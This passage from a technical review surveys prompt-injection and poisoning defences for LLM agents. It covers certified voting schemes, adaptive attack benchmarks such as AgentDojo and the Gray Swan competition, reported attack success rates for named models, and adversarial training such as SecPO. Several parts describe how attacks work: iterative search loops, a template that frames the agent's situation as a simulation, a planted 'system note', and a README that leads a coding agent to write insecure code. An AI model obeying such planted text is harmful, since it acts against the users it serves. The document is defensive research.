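3. Have a judge model label each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and return an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 notes is malicious, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 25%. Treating every such draw as a malicious answer, the probability that at least three of the five answers are malicious is

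10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%

which is the paper's certificate for one planted note. It holds whatever the note says, but it depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

The bound is low only if the attacker has planted very few notes. With two among the 20, it rises to 40.2%, and with three to 68.4%. Keeping it near 10% takes about 19 retrieved notes for each malicious one. *SMSR* suggests limiting how much each user can write, detecting duplicates and keeping audit logs, but the certificate then depends on how well these controls work. The paper criticizes RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG for assuming a known number of corrupted documents, yet its own bound relies on a similar assumption.

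The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs three of the five answers. With three possible labels, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is "neither". If such ties went to the attacker, the bound would have to cover every case with at least two contaminated draws, and the probability of drawing at least two is 37%.

The judge is a bigger problem. The test questions were about the policies of an invented company, and each scenario came with a correct answer and a malicious one. A deployed judge would have to detect a false spending limit without access to the true one. If it could do that reliably, the system could discard the malicious answers and wouldn't need a vote.

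The main test ran 15 scenarios 30 times each with one planted note, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of the 450 trials. *SMSR* describes this as safely below the 10.4% bound, but the 95% confidence interval, 5.8% to 10.9%, includes the bound. In a smaller store of 11 notes, where the bound is 41.5%, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials with a direct note and 43.1% with a reworded one. These results are consistent with the bound, allowing for sampling error, but they don't confirm it because they cover only the notes written for the test.

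There is better evidence that the defence has some practical value. When the attacker planted the note through ordinary conversation, it cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials. But a simpler defence with no certificate, which compares the agent's answer with one given without any memory, let only 3.8% of attacks succeed in the main test. *SMSR* also needs ten model calls per question.

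### Ruling out one particular output

All the certificates so far aim to keep an answer correct or unchanged. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes *stability*, the guarantee that the output stays the same, from *validity*, the guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity matches the kind of claim the previous section made about agents, which rules out certain actions and leaves the others open.

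Here the attacker corrupts training data rather than planting text in what the model reads later. The defence splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A corrupted example affects only the model trained on its group, so it changes at most one vote, and the rule for counting votes is the same as for documents.

Suppose 20 such models choose an email assistant's next action, with 9 votes for "reply", 8 for "archive" and 3 for "forward". An attacker can change the outcome to "archive" by corrupting a single model, so the choice has no stability certificate. If the attacker wants "forward" to win, corrupting three models brings the count to 7, 7 and 6 at best, and "forward" still loses. A fourth corrupted model can produce a tie, and a fifth can make "forward" win. The vote is therefore certified against forwarding for up to three corrupted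 models.

In their main test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 tool-use examples among 500 copies of a small language model. In the median case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. A certified choice can still be wrong, since the system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running all 500 models in sequence on one graphics card took 150 seconds, while a single model took 0.3 seconds.

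Validity certificates can also cover longer text. In a separate test with 20 small models and one corrupted training example, the certified stable part of an answer averaged about 6 tokens, while the models were certified not to reproduce a given harmful answer for 20 to 25 tokens. As with domain certification, the certificate covers only one exact wording. Listing the forbidden outputs is more realistic for a tool call because its format is fixed, although the list for "forward" would have to include every address the attacker might use.

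This proof covers tool selection but not prompt injection, because all 500 models read the same email and one planted instruction could mislead them all. Agents that vote on what to do have the same weakness unless they read different sources.

Testing a random sample of attacks doesn't give a proof either. If a tester tries 300 randomly generated injections and the agent never chooses the attacker's tool, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%, but only for injections generated in the same way. The 10.4% in *SMSR* is different because the defender introduces the randomness, as in randomized smoothing.

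### The email assistant

Validity applies to prompt injection only if the voters are separate sources rather than separately trained models. Suppose the assistant processes each message in an inbox alone and forwards mail only if messages from at least two senders call for the same forward. An attacker who controls one sender then can't cause a forward, whatever they write, unless an honest message also calls for it.

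Voting has trouble when only one message contains the information the user needs. Suppose the user asks when tomorrow's meeting starts. Out of 50 messages, the organizer's says three o'clock, a stranger's says five, and the other 48 lead to the answer "I don't know". If those 48 answers count, "I don't know" wins by 48 votes to 1, so the assistant resists the stranger's message but fails to answer the question. If they don't count, the result is a 1–1 tie. RobustRAG's keyword filter would then keep both times, because with only two answers a single mention is enough.

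Masking doesn't help here either. Hiding the stranger's message gives the right time, but hiding the organizer's message removes the only evidence for it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Web searches often meet this condition because many pages repeat the same fact, but private email often doesn't.

The same problem affects actions. If the user has asked the assistant to send people the files they request, and Bob asks for a report, only his message calls for sending it. The two-sender rule therefore blocks Bob's request just as it blocks the attacker's. Lowering the threshold to one sender would allow both.

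Tasks that require combining messages are also difficult. If one message asks for an address and another contains it, the model can't write the reply from either message alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such tasks into simpler questions and answering each separately, but each question may again depend on a single message.

Even when several messages agree, the software should count senders rather than messages, since one stranger can send many. Opening ten email accounts isn't hard, so the certificate also needs to restrict who counts as a separate sender, for example to people already in the user's contacts.

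## Testing injection defences with attackers that adapt

Voting can't certify an email assistant that has to act on a single message, so most of the evidence about injection defences comes from attacking them. The result depends heavily on how the tester chooses the attacks. Suppose a designer has 500 known injections that all begin with the same sentence, and builds a filter that searches for that sentence. The attack success rate (ASR) on this list is 0%, but any attacker who writes a different first sentence gets past the filter.

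### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the most popular benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates four sets of applications with 74 tools in total. Each set comes with requests a user might make, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every request with every goal in the same set gives 629 cases.

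| Environment | User requests | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |

1. The software plants the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with its tools.
3. One short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal. They look at what actually changed, for example whether money left the account.

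Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The benchmark reports utility without attacks, utility under attack, and ASR. The last two don't have to add up to 100%. If an agent carries out the attacker's goal in 20 of 100 cases, and in another 15 gets distracted and achieves neither the attacker's goal nor the user's, its ASR is 20% and its utility under attack is at most 65%.

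AgentDojo's main built-in attack is a fixed template that tells the agent to complete another task before the user's. In 2024, the built-in attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating these attacks as a permanent test. The attacks were not tailored to the model they targeted, and it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one attack. Many designers still later reported near-zero attack success rates against fixed attacks.

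### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. All the attacks repeat the same four steps.

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of writing candidates, using what worked.

For example, if one planted email gets no reaction and another makes the assistant mention the attacker's request without acting on it, the second scores higher. The attacker then bases the next candidates on it.

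The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient.** This is GCG, the suffix search from the section on text. They considered such methods unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and the score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts the model's weights towards whatever scored well.
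- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts stored in a database, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The attack may query the target up to 800 times per case.
- **People.** Over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% for most of the twelve defences. Two of them only change the prompt: Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Their ASRs were as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks but rose above 95% under the search attack. The ASR for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2% to 96%.

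The results also depend on the underlying model. These are ASRs on a set of 80 AgentDojo cases, with utility measured on the full benchmark without attacks:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
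| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, results from the fixed attack don't distinguish any of these defences from no defence. Results from the search attack do, and they show that the 95% figure for Spotlighting and sandwiching doesn't hold for every model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the two defences hardly slowed the attacker. Successful searches took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either of the two.

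PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut utility by almost half. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarize the tool results. If both runs make any of the same tool calls, MELON raises an alarm, because those calls probably came from planted text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the model writing the attacks had no description of this mechanism. When the researchers added a description to that model's prompt, it soon found texts that gave the malicious instruction only if the agent was working on the user's real task, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

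### What a success rate means

The 0% for GPT-5 Mini, measured on 80 cases, has a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3.7%. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in 80 independent cases is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which equals 5% at that limit. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. The limit applies only to the attack tested, on cases like those in the test, and the search attack succeeded against the same model 75% of the time.

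A low success rate per attempt can also become a high one over many attempts. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding at each attempt in every case, ASR@100 is 63%. But if it always succeeds in one case in a hundred and never in the others, ASR@100 is 1%, the same as the ASR for a single attempt. Real agents usually fall in between, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier section showed, so testers have to measure ASR@*k* directly. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt may do even better than independence predicts.

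Rates with different denominators aren't comparable either. The 69% for sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 queries succeeded. In the human contest, 0.2% of submissions got past the same defence on the same model, in a single scenario. Both figures are accurate, but the second includes every participant's failed attempts in its denominator.

Per-submission success rates are a poor way to compare defences for the same reason. In the contest, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. This is probably because the two versions of the challenge attracted different people or different numbers of repeated submissions, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

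### People against automated attackers

For image classifiers, simple algorithms such as PGD find adversarial examples far better than people can. In 2025, people were still better at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues compared the contest participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had tried. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

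The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The evidence supports using many skilled people as testers, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of another competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's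 reply to the user.

Participants broke every model, with an ASR per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken Opus 4.5 in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 35%. This comparison is rough because participants didn't divide their attempts evenly, but it suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. The number of successes still grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

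Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones will give a misleadingly good result. An attacker who finds a way past a robust model can probably reuse it on other models. One template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

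The rates Dziemian and colleagues report average over all attempts, including clumsy ones, so they can't be an upper bound on what the best attacker achieves. The paper describes them as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn because participants had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which tool call to aim for. The organizers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models.

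### Automated attacks in 2026

Automated attacks are easier to repeat than contests, so their quality matters for routine testing. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP, which uses one language model to write attacks and another to score them, then keeps developing the best branches. On 80 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2% and GCG 24.1%, even though only GCG had access to the model's gradients. Replacing tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient. Gradients made testing efficient for images but seem to add very little for agents.

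Against GPT-5, TAP's average ASR was 4.7%, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the cases over four separate searches. By the union bound from an earlier section, four single runs at 4.7% could reach at most 18.8%, so the 30% must count more than four runs per case. Hofer and colleagues ran each finished attack six times, so they evidently counted a search as successful if any of its six runs succeeded.

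The 4.7% for GPT-5 is compatible with the 75% for GPT-5 Mini in the 2025 tests. Hofer and colleagues used a different model, tried at most about a hundred candidates per search, and averaged over repeated runs of the finished attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which model writes the attacks. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker reduced the ASR of general-purpose attacks on Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%. Attacking models also refuse. GPT-5-mini sometimes returned nothing, and sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection. A low ASR can therefore result from the attacker's safety training.

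*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Luna reached an attack success rate of 29% as an attacker because it often refused, while three other models reached at least 50%.

MetaPI is a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. It runs an agent on a normal task, finds text in the record of the run that an outsider could have written, and chooses an outcome that the outsider has no right to decide. It then searches for an injection that causes that outcome and runs the attack in the original environment. The benchmarks developers use to measure their agents' abilities change much faster than AgentDojo does, and MetaPI is meant to keep injection tests as realistic as those benchmarks.

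The first version has 183 attacks on tasks for a personal assistant (AppWorld), a customer-service agent (VitaBench) and a command-line agent (Terminal-Bench). The following table shows ASRs for agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The figures in brackets are utility without attacks.

| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (83%) | 46% (96%) | 44% (82%) |
| Sandwiching | 21% (74%) | 25% (89%) | 22% (69%) |
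| Spotlighting | 25% (80%) | 20% (93%) | 38% (78%) |
| MELON | 35% (65%) | 26% (89%) | 27% (67%) |
| PromptArmor (detector) | 35% (78%) | 44% (91%) | 36% (82%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defences they tested combined good security with good utility. CaMeL, an enforcement system, was the only one that stopped every attack it faced, but it completed far fewer tasks. Attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take, such as by altering the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action.

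MetaPI's attack success rates against Spotlighting, 20% to 38% compared with 95% or more in the 2025 search, are probably lower because of how it was tested and not because the defence is much stronger. MetaPI stopped each search after 12 rounds to save computation, and it used different tasks and a different model. Its samples are also small, and the difference between sandwiching and Spotlighting on AppWorld is about two attacks.

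### Rates that developers report

Anthropic now reports its injection results separately by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards outside the model are on. The figures below are for three of its 2026 models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and its article *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported the Opus 4.8 figures. The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's July system card and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

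| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | on | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 1 | off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | all, in 129 scenarios | on | 0% |

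The rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for the model would be misleading. Anthropic ran the same browser test on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, so their rates without safeguards can be compared, and they show a large improvement. The last row must be with safeguards on, since the rate without them is 3.7%. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%, and this applies only to attackers like the ones Anthropic used.

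For comparisons between companies, the best available figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark that tests every model in the same way. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the Opus 5 card, the ASRs within 15 attempts were:

| Model | Developer | ASR@15 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
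| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%, which would give about 3% over 15 independent attempts.

A good rank on one test doesn't guarantee a good rank on another. Sonnet 5 does worse than Opus 5 in this table, but in the browser test without safeguards its ASR was 0.93%, a quarter of Opus 5's. Mythos 5 ranks second in the table, yet attackers succeeded against it 29.7% of the time in the browser.

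According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on one kind of tool, so it isn't comparable with any of this. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned high scores against known attacks.

The Gray Swan competition provides a partial outside check because two government institutes took part. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition, far below the 4.7% given earlier for a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces the 4.7% figure to a Gray Swan benchmark. That benchmark used only very strong attacks, while the competition counted every attempt and usually required the attacker to hide the result.

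### Whether such attackers are realistic

Adaptive tests give the attacker hundreds of queries, plenty of computing power and often a description of the defence. A stranger who emails someone's assistant normally has none of these. They can't watch the assistant's tool calls, and they may get only a few attempts before someone notices. On this view, an ASR of 95% in such a test is a poor measure of the danger to an ordinary user.

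Nasr and colleagues reply that they aim to test whether a defence works, rather than how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. A defence may legitimately rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but Nasr and colleagues don't think a day on a cluster of graphics cards is too much.

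In their own data, the search did not need an unlimited budget. Median query counts for successful attacks ranged from 13 to 110. Attackers can often make these queries in private by subscribing to the same assistant and sending messages to themselves. The transfer results suggest that attacks developed on one strong model often work on others. Practising on a small open model is less useful. When Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under 2% succeeded.

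The objection is therefore weak for widely available products and stronger for a company's private agent, whose tools and instructions an outsider can't see. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. A private agent may well be safer than its ASR under a full adaptive attack suggests, but to show this, its designers would have to test it with skilled attackers who have the same limited access and number of attempts as a real outsider.

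## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Filters and changes to the prompt leave the model just as likely to follow any planted instruction that gets past them. Early training methods used fixed, simple injections and failed against adaptive attackers. Newer ones use the min-max objective from adversarial training for images and search for strong injections during training.

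### Separate roles for trusted and untrusted text

A model can learn to ignore instructions from untrusted sources only if its input shows which text came from those sources. Chat models receive their context as a series of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool". In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks these roles and trains the model to follow an instruction in lower-ranked text only if it fits the higher-ranked instructions. StruQ, from 2025, gives untrusted data its own role and trains the model to answer as if any instructions planted in that data weren't there.

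In the email assistant, the request to summarize the inbox would have the user role, and the stranger's message would have the data role. As Chen, Peng and colleagues explain in *SecPO* (2026), well-written software for assembling the context keeps text in its assigned role. The stranger can imitate the markers that open a user message, but the imitation stays in the data role.

The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but whether the model respects them depends on its training. The open model GPT-OSS-20B has the instruction hierarchy built in, but *PIPETTE* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded against it in 47% of AgentDojo cases, and that an adaptive search succeeded in 37 of 40. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 72% against GPT-5 with the instruction hierarchy.

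### Preference training on simulated injections

SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign, both from 2025, train on pairs of responses, one wanted and one unwanted. Meta-SecAlign builds the pairs from an ordinary collection of instructions, so nobody has to label anything:

1. Take an instruction and its data, such as "summarize this email" and the email.
2. Pick another instruction at random, such as "write a poem about rain", and insert it at the beginning or end of the email.
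3. Run the undefended model on the original instruction and clean email to get the wanted response, here a summary. Run it on the planted instruction to get the unwanted response, here a poem.

The training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for making one response more likely than another. Let *x* be the clean input, *x*′ the injected input, *y*⁺ the wanted response and *y*⁻ the unwanted one. π gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π₀ those of the undefended model. The loss is

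−ln σ( β ln[π(*y*⁺|*x*′) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*′)] − β ln[π(*y*⁻|*x*′) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*′)] )

- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the summary has become since training began, given the injected email.
- The second logarithm measures the same for the poem, and the loss subtracts it.
- β scales the difference. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1. The scaled difference is the margin, *m*.
- σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)) converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is 0 and 0.02 when it is 4.

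Training therefore makes the summary more likely relative to the poem, but this effect weakens as the model moves away from π₀. Under certain assumptions, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing a reward for good responses minus β times the KL divergence between π and π₀ on the injected input. In ordinary uses of DPO, the KL penalty stops the model from losing its general abilities, but here it keeps the model close to π₀, which writes the poem.

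### The SecPO loss

Chen is also the first author of StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, so SecPO, from October 2026, partly corrects earlier work by the same researchers. It changes what the model should stay close to. An ideal defended model, which Chen and colleagues call the oracle, would meet two requirements:

- Security: on an injected input, it behaves as if the injection were absent, so π*(·|*x*′) = π*(·|*x*).
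- Utility: on a clean input, it behaves like the undefended model, so π*(·|*x*) = π₀(·|*x*).

Together these give

π*(·|*x*′) = π₀(·|*x*)

Nobody has such a model, but its probabilities on the training inputs are available anyway. The trainer made *x*′ by adding an injection to *x*, and can simply run the undefended model on *x*. SecPO therefore replaces *x*′ with *x* wherever π₀ appears in the DPO loss:

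−ln σ( β ln[π(*y*⁺|*x*′) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β ln[π(*y*⁻|*x*′) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

For example, suppose the undefended model gives the two responses these log-probabilities:

| Input | Summary | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean email | −20 | −40 |
| Injected email | −40 | −20 |

Suppose also that, after some training, the new model treats the injected email exactly as the undefended model treats the clean one, with −20 for the summary and −40 for the poem. The DPO margin is then 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4, while the SecPO margin is 0. An example changes the model in proportion to σ(−margin), which is 0.018 for DPO and 0.5 for SecPO. The model has therefore almost stopped learning from this example under DPO, while the example's effect is about 28 times as strong under SecPO.

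In general, SecPO multiplies each example's effect under DPO by

(1 + *e*^*m*) / (1 + *e*^(*m* − βΔ))

where *m* is the DPO margin and Δ is how far the injection shifts the undefended model's preference from the wanted response to the unwanted one. In the example, the poem goes from 20 below the summary to 20 above it, so Δ is 40 and βΔ is 4. If an injection has no effect on the undefended model, Δ is 0 and the factor is 1. Both losses push the model in the same direction on any single example, so SecPO amounts to giving more weight to the injections that work.

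The proof that SecPO leads towards the oracle assumes unlimited data and preference labels that follow a particular statistical model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover their own pairs, which have fixed labels. Experiments support the loss better than the proof does.

### Searching for attacks during training

SecPO's other change is to train on strong injections. For each batch of examples, the software does the following:

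1. Plant a simple injection in each example, as Meta-SecAlign does.
2. Have an attacking model propose eight rewrites of each injection.
3. Run the current version of the model in training on all of them.
4. Have a judge model score each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, explain the score and suggest improvements.
5. Keep the best rewrite and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in total.
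6. Update the model's weights using the SecPO loss on the best injection found.

One injection from this search appears in the data for a request to write a program that finds prime numbers. It repeats the request, then adds a "system note" that the answer must end with an anagram of "fire" as a validation step.

The search takes far more computation than the equivalent step for images. Mądry and colleagues needed only seven PGD steps per CIFAR-10 image. This search tries up to 240 candidate injections per example, and for each candidate one model writes the text, another writes a full response and a third grades it. Over the 19,157 training examples, that could mean as many as 4.6 million candidates. Chen and colleagues also tried a method closer to PGD that makes continuous adjustments to the numbers representing the tokens. It was faster but didn't produce an effective defence.

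Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or about 54 GPU-seconds per example, not counting the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. The fastest gradient attacks on text take about a minute of GPU time per example for the attack alone, so the search doesn't use much less compute. But many of its queries can run in parallel, and it produces readable text, while gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

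Training for the larger Qwen3.6-27B reused the injections found against Llama, which cut the time to 7 hours on 8 cards. This isn't strictly adversarial training, because the attacks were generated against a different model. The best-known SecPO results come from this version.

### What the loss and the attacks each contribute

The ablation uses SEP, a benchmark in which the model carries out one instruction on a piece of text and calls no tools. Two search attacks, Genetic and TAP, made up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model, made ten attempts per case. Each figure is the share of 1,024 cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

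| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, DPO, simple injections | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 8B, DPO, searched injections | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 8B, SecPO, searched injections | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B, DPO, simple injections | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 27B, DPO, reused injections | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 27B, SecPO, reused injections | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

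Both changes contribute to the improvement. On Llama, most of it comes from the stronger injections. On Qwen, nearly all the improvement against PISmith also comes from the injections, but the SecPO loss contributes more than they do against Genetic, perhaps because injections found against a smaller model are less effective on Qwen. The changes were added in a fixed order, so this comparison doesn't show how well the SecPO loss works with simple injections alone. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within about one percentage point across all these versions.

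The test attacks differ only partly from PAIR, the attack used in training. Like PAIR, Genetic and TAP use one language model to rewrite injections and another to score them. PISmith differs more, and SecPO did even better against it, though that test allowed the attacker far fewer attempts per case.

The improvement carried over to agents even though none of the training examples involved tools. On the 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues used, with their Genetic attack and 800 attempts per case, ASR@800 was 81.3% for undefended Qwen, 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% for SecPO. All three models also had AgentDojo's version of sandwiching. SecPO's 8.8% is seven of the 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. Meta-SecAlign's interval is about 68% to 87%, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the two.

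The SecPO model still uses what it reads to decide what to do. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent has to change its plans because of what it finds, it completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The SecPO model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget.

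### Attacks that still work

Chen and colleagues examined the successful attacks, seven from AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP. The version of the DTaP benchmark they used contains 1,838 fixed but strong injections, and SecPO had lowered the ASR on it from 50.8% to 7.6%. Many of the injections that still succeed present an extra action as a necessary part of the user's task, rather than instructing the agent to drop that task.

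In one case, the user asks a coding agent to repair a Python environment. According to a README file in the project, the tests will pass only if the agent also creates a helper program that uses an outdated, insecure hash function. The agent repairs the environment, then writes and runs the helper. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

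An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without injecting an instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to conclude that it should download the attacker's package. The right response to train for is unclear, because a careful person could draw the same conclusion from the same report.

Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved, and they state several limits of their work. SecPO relies on the software always labeling trusted and untrusted text correctly. Its training data teaches the model to disregard injected content but doesn't cover cases where the user has authorized the agent to follow an instruction in the data. The main experiments ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Testing was also too expensive to check systematically how much the results depend on the training settings.

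### Other attackers and training signals

Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 also train on generated attacks, but they differ in how closely the attacker follows the model it attacks. *RAISED* (2026), by Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the model to invent tasks, solve them and write injections for them. The copy does not see the user's request when it writes the injections. Reasoning-enabled task alignment (RETA), an earlier method by the same four researchers as PIPETTE, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, but only once and against a frozen model.

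ARLAS, CoER and AdvSim2Real train the attacker and the agent together, so the attacks can change as the agent improves. An agent trained only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to older ones, so ARLAS and CoER reuse earlier attackers, and AdvSim2Real reuses earlier attacks. The attacker in CoER (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) can also plant several injections during one task and revise later ones based on how the agent responded to the first.

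An agent often fails without any attack, so the attacker should be rewarded only for failures its injection causes. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that simulates web pages to replay a successful run up to a chosen step, insert an injection there and let the agent continue. The attacker is rewarded only if the run then fails.

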